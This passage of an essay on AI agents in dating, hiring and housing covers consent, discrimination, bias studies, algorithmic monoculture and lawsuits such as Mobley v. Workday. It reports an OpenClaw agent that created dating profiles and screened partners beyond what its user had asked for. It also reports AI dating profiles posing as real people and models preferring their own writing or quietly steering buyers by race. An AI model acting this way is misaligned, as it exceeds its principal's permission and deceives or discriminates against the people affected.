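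Some deception goes beyond failing to label messages as AI-written. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that Anthropic uncovered a studio running more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users, in which three in four profiles were AI. Labels could not have made those conversations fair, because the AI profiles represented no real person whom users could meet.

### Talking about people who never agreed

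In February 2026, AFP reported on a user named Luo who had told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent then began screening potential dates for him on MoltMatch, an experimental site where agents look for partners for the people who run them, according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026). Luo had given it permission to explore but hadn't asked it to find him a partner.

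AFP also found that one of the site's most popular profiles, "June Wu", used a real person's photos without permission. The profile ranked third "most wanted" with only nine matches, so the site was probably small. The OECD's incident monitor lists these cases in *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), but its entry is an AI-generated summary and adds little independent confirmation.

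An agent should need a clear yes from its principal before it publishes a profile of them. Otherwise it can embarrass the principal and mislead everyone who responds, because the principal may not be looking for a partner. The person in the stolen photos may never have opened an account, so no privacy setting on the site could help them. To protect them, the site would have to check that a profile belongs to the person it shows before other people or agents can see it.

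Harder cases arise when two agents discuss whether their principals would suit each other. In the dating survey, people minded this less than direct contact with an agent, and an average user was more likely than not to find it at least funny enough to watch. But one of the agents in that question was the respondent's own, so the result doesn't show that people who never agreed to have an agent would accept two agents discussing them.

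It seems reasonable for an agent to read someone's dating profile and judge whether its principal might like them, as a human visitor would. It is much less reasonable for the agent to combine the profile with the person's old social-media posts, guess at their health or finances, or run trial dates with a simulated version of them. People post dating profiles so that others can decide whether to write to them, and most would be surprised to learn of these other uses.

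The simplest way to get consent for direct contact is a setting that lets agents write to someone, and it should be off by default. A platform could instead predict who is receptive from their behaviour, as Leshchikova and colleagues propose for working services. That would cover more users, but the platform would contact some people based on a guess when it could have asked them.

### Refusing without a penalty

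A right to refuse does little good if people lose out by using it. Some employers now require an interview with software, and candidates who object have to give up their chance at the job. *Better Together* (2025) cites a trial of about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%. The requirement was most likely to put off women and the best-qualified applicants. An employer that offers no alternative can therefore lose good candidates.

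Offering people a choice causes a subtler problem, because what they choose reveals something about them. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 78% of applicants in a study by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel chose an AI interviewer when given the option, and there was evidence that those with lower test scores were more likely to do so.

Suppose, for example, that 500 of 1,000 applicants are strong and 500 are weak, and that 330 of the strong ones and 450 of the weak ones choose the AI. Of the 780 applicants (78%) who choose the AI, 42% are strong, compared with 77% of the 220 who ask for a human. An employer who knows these proportions has reason, before the interview starts, to think better of an applicant who refuses the AI and worse of one who accepts it.

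Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes an experiment by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that studied this with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Some got a human interviewer, some got an AI and some could choose. The researchers then used the results to model three situations:

- If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain and employers lose. Applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better, and employers hire more people, including more who don't suit the job.
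- If employers use the choice and applicants don't realise it, employers hire more accurately. Strong applicants gain and weak ones lose.
- If everyone knows that the choice counts, employers and strong applicants gain slightly, and weak applicants still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

The second situation is the hardest to defend because the employer presents the choice as a courtesy and then uses it as a test that applicants don't know they are taking. Telling applicants about the test would be more honest, but the third situation shows that it wouldn't protect weaker applicants. A candidate's own loyal agent should warn them that their choice may affect the employer's decision.

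An employer could promise to ignore whether an applicant chose a human or an AI interviewer, but it would lose useful information, and applicants could not check that it kept the promise. It could hide the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision, though a transcript may show who asked the questions. Assigning interviewers at random removes the signal but forces some people to talk to a machine against their wishes. The researchers' simulations produced the best overall results when employers combined human and AI screening. If every applicant had both interviews, there would be no choice to reveal anything, but the employer would save less of its recruiters' time.

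## When do loyal agents discriminate, and can the same people be shut out everywhere?

In most places, someone using a dating app can lawfully refuse to meet people of a particular ethnicity. Landlords and employers generally can't turn people away for that reason, so an agent acting for them must refuse an instruction that a dating agent may follow.

The US Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to reject people because of their race, colour, religion, sex, national origin or disability, or because they have children. But in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case against the matching site Roommate.com, that the Act doesn't cover people choosing someone to share their own home. So an agent told to find "a woman, no children" has to check whether its principal is letting out a flat or looking for a flatmate.

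### Instructions an agent should refuse

Suppose a landlord tells an agent to reject families with children. Loyalty doesn't require the agent to obey, because under the Restatement of Agency an agent's duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones. The agent should tell the landlord that it won't apply the rule, and why. Ignoring the rule without saying so would deceive the landlord. If the agent applied a substitute, such as rejecting everyone who asks about local schools, it would still discriminate, and the discrimination would be harder to detect.

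The agent still knows what the landlord wants. If the landlord then turns down three families in a row for vague reasons, a provider that keeps screening applications is probably helping the landlord discriminate and should stop.

If a company has agents on both sides, an information wall would normally keep the landlord's instructions from a renter's agent, so the company could keep sending families to a landlord it knows will reject them. It could protect these families without revealing anything the landlord said by refusing to introduce anyone to that landlord.

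### Steering by race or religion

Fair-housing law also restricts what brokers do when nobody has asked them to discriminate. For example, it bars steering, which means guiding people towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race, religion or another protected trait. A broker who tells a Black couple that they wouldn't feel comfortable in a white suburb is steering them, even if the broker means well.

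Buyers can choose where to live for any reason. But if a buyer asks a broker to leave out neighbourhoods with many Black residents, the broker must refuse. The broker can search by price, size and any location the buyer names, and leave the buyer to choose from the results.

AI agents could follow the same rule. An agent could search for homes within a mile of a mosque if the buyer asked for that, because the buyer would have named a kind of place. But it could not suggest the same streets on the guess that a buyer called Ahmed is Muslim.

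Agents that learn from behaviour could break this rule without being told to. The home-buying assistant that notices a buyer's taste for large windows could also notice that the buyer skips every house in a Black neighbourhood, and stop showing houses there. The buyer might never know this had happened. A provider can test for this by giving the agent the same budget and requirements under different names and comparing the neighbourhoods it recommends. It can also check whether skipping a few houses makes the agent drop whole areas.

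### Lawful preferences that harm a group

A dating agent should usually follow an explicit ethnic filter. Nobody is owed a date, and introducing people to someone who has already ruled them out wastes their time.

But the filters add up. Suppose a group makes up 10% of an app's users, and 60% of everyone else filters it out. Its members can then match with at most 46% of the app's users, no matter how well their agents represent them.

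The steering rule suggests a compromise in which an agent may carry out a user's own choice but shouldn't make it for them. If a user turns down six Asian men in a row, the agent shouldn't conclude that the user wants to see no more Asian men. The provider can also decide not to offer an ethnic filter, since loyalty to users doesn't oblige it to build every tool they might want. But some people from minorities use such filters to find each other, and they would lose that option.

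### Do models treat equal candidates equally?

Researchers usually test for hiring bias by changing only a name, or another sign of race or sex, and comparing the results. Jack & Jill's *A guide to bias in AI for recruitment* (2026) reports that in the company's own test of 13 language models, the models evaluated the same candidates differently 23% of the time when only such demographic signs changed. The guide doesn't say how often evaluations varied when a model was given an identical CV again, so some of the 23% may be randomness rather than bias.

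The guide also cites outside research that found a clearer direction of bias. In one test on more than 500 job listings, models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Another test, with 361,000 CVs, found that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, gave lower scores specifically to Black men. These are older models, and Jack & Jill sells specialised recruiting software as an alternative to general models. But its guide also reports that human players in its own timed game picked the man 35% of the time and an equally qualified woman 25% of the time.

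Removing names doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Software from one company, pymetrics, recommended or rejected them based on how they played, without using their names or CVs.

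American regulators test for adverse impact by comparing a group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold.

However, an overall figure can hide discrimination in particular jobs. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. Employers accept 40 Black and 80 white applicants for the first job, and 80 Black and 40 white applicants for the second. Each group has 120 acceptances in total, but within each job one group's acceptance rate is half the other's, a ratio of 0.5.

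Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and that 26% of Black people's applications went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Recommending both groups at the same rate as the most successful group would have advanced about 41,000 more of their applications. These results cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race, and an employer can sometimes justify a gap by showing that the test measures what the job needs. The results still show that a provider should check for adverse impact in every job it screens for, because a good average across clients is weak evidence about any one of them.

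A human recruiter may not catch the mistakes. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was writing job requirements and interview questions and summarising candidates' answers. A recruiter who sees only the AI's summary of an interview can't easily notice what it left out.

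### A preference for its own writing

Models can also favour applicants who use the same model to write their applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They had several models rewrite only the opening summary, using the facts in the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, seeing only the two summaries.

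After the researchers controlled for writing quality, most of the larger models still strongly preferred their own summaries. The researchers measured this preference as a model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the other one. Across the major models, the difference ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. A difference of 82 points means the model picked its own summary about 91% of the time.

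In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If people who wrote their own had a 20% chance, those who used the model would have about a 25% to 32% chance. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Models were less consistent when they compared their own work with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to Llama 3.3's by 69 points and to GPT-4o's by 28, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference.

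This is a serious problem for a company that supplies agents to both sides. If the same model runs the agent that writes a candidate's profile and the agent that reads it for the employer, candidates who use the company's agent may beat equally good candidates who wrote their own applications or used an agent from elsewhere. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, but the company would benefit because candidates would have a reason to sign up.

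Xu and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, and adding votes from smaller models with a weaker preference for their own writing. The two methods cut the bias by between 17% and 63%. A provider could go further by extracting the same facts from every application and scoring only those, at least for jobs that don't involve writing. It should also repeat the experiment on its current models, since the ones tested date from 2024.

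### When several employers share a model

A biased or careless employer does less damage if applicants can try elsewhere. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject that candidate is 0.2⁵, or 0.032% (about one in 3,000). If all five rely on the same model and it gives the same result each time, the chance is 20%.

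The main worry about monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, is that they will make the same mistakes and so reject the same people everywhere. The pymetrics data show something similar. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions had been independent.

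Some of the company's models would have accepted these people. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants needed to try 25 positions of the kind they might plausibly apply for to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

Some of this pattern may reflect real differences between applicants, because a weak applicant should expect more rejections than a strong one, even from employers that don't share software. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to large American firms and found rejections that did look independent. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the experiment's designers made the fictional applicants about equally appealing.

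#### Do different models solve the problem?

Even if employers buy models from different companies, the models may still agree too much to prevent monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

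The researchers then simulated employers that each used a language model to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that 20% were probably unsuited to the job, but the result suggests that applying to an employer with a different supplier doesn't guarantee a candidate an independent assessment.

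### Who gains from a shared model?

The example of five employers leaves out the other applicants. If a shared model wrongly rejects a good candidate, the employers will usually hire other people, who gain from the mistake. Peng and Garg (2023) modelled the whole market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* to see who those people are.

In their setup, all employers would agree on who the best applicants are if they could see true ability, but they see only an estimate with some error. Employers that share a model all get the same estimate, while employers with separate models make independent errors. Applicants have their own random preferences between employers, there are fewer jobs than applicants, and the outcome is a stable matching.

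Peng and Garg simulated a market with twice as many applicants as jobs. True ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each estimate of it can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. When employers share a model, they fill their jobs by accepting everyone whose estimate is above 0.5, so an applicant with ability *v* gets a job with probability *v*.

When employers use separate models, an applicant needs only one employer to overestimate them enough, so all employers must set a higher mark. With 25 employers, the mark is about 0.96. The table gives an applicant's chances in each case.

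| Applicant's true ability | Any job, shared model | Any job, separate models | First-choice job, shared model | First-choice job, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | Over 99% | 90% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Employers do worse with the shared model. Their hires have an average ability of 0.67, compared with 0.75 if they hired only the best half. With many employers, separate models bring the average close to 0.75, even though each is as unreliable as the shared model.

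Weaker applicants gain from a shared model because its mistakes get some of them hired. Stronger applicants are more likely to end up without a job, but those who succeed get their favourite employer, since an applicant who passes with one employer passes with all. A strong candidate who badly needs any job should prefer separate models, while one with savings might accept the risk of a shared model.

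A shared model also changes what a candidate's agent should do. Peng and Garg show that sending more applications helps under separate models but not under a shared one, where the agent might as well apply only to its principal's favourite employer. That would relieve congestion and help people who can't apply widely.

### Is monoculture always harmful?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whichever models employers use. In the paper's example, three candidates compete for two jobs. If the employers share a model that ranks candidates at random, a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of the six possible rankings. If each employer has its own random ranking, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the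 36 combinations, so the chance is one in three either way.

They also point out that a candidate rejected by one employer may still be hired by the next. If every employer ranks the same candidate second, that candidate loses the first job but gets the second, because the top candidate has already taken the first.

Both arguments assume that employers fill their jobs from a ranking. They apply less well to software with a fixed pass mark, such as pymetrics, if employers leave a job open when too few people pass. Employers who share a ranking may also compete for the same few candidates and fail to hire anyone, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. The total number of unemployed people doesn't show whether a particular person has been considered fairly.

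Sharing one model could either help or harm groups. If every available model puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group will suffer, while separate models might each exclude a different group. If no model is that biased, a shared model can't exclude a whole group, but separate models still could by chance. A shared model also makes discrimination easier to find and fix because an auditor has only one system to examine, but a fault affects every employer until someone finds it.

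Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of information a stronger objection to monoculture. Employers who use different models collectively learn more than they would from a single model of the same quality. Combining many models into one by averaging their scores could remedy this, doing as well as separate models or better. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that averaging language models would remove less error than one might hope.

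A provider with agents on both sides can see that one candidate has failed with ten employers, while each employer sees only its own rejection. A simpler option is that the provider could pass that candidate's next application to a human recruiter who hasn't seen the earlier scores. The candidate's agent could also tell the candidate which employers don't use the provider's screening, although this would send business away from the provider.

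### Who is liable for biased screening?

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case, a judge has let applicants sue a supplier of screening software as an agent of its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday but not the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

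The agent theory relies on federal employment law, which counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Rita Lin accepted that this definition could cover Workday because its software allegedly did more than mechanically apply each employer's criteria. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue disparate impact, which means that a practice harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

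One difficulty with this theory is that a principal normally controls its agent, and employers can't inspect Workday's model. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, and that employers have it because they can switch features off, override a recommendation or cancel the contract. On this view, a company that only stores applications in a searchable database would not be liable, but one that scores candidates could be. A recruiting service that introduces candidates to employers may be liable even without this theory, because federal law directly bans discrimination by employment agencies.

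The case grew in June 2026, when Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law from people who live and applied for jobs outside California, because it allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps to screen out people with disabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

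More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group and to refuse a wider class action. Workday argues that its customers choose and configure the features. It has also argued that the age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. The court hearing the case hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

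Federal agencies are now less likely to bring such cases. The employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, and that April an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for agencies. The order didn't change the statutes, so people like Mobley can still sue. New York and New Jersey have adopted their own disparate-impact rules, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

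According to Jack & Jill's guide, a California suit against Eightfold, another maker of recruiting software, alleges that the company broke a consumer-reporting law by using candidates' data to score them without their consent. Such a claim doesn't require proof of bias, which helps applicants who never see their scores. The suit could matter to any matching service that builds profiles of people for employers to search.

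The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems used in recruitment as high-risk, so both the companies that make them and the employers that use them have duties such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules until as late as December 2027. Compliance guides that still give the August date, including Jack & Jill's, may be out of date.

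The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent on this basis over its software, which scored applicants for landlords. They said that the software relied heavily on credit history and ignored the housing vouchers that would pay much of their rent, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants most. In 2023 a federal judge let the case go ahead even though SafeRent wasn't the landlord. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders unless outside experts had checked the score for fairness.
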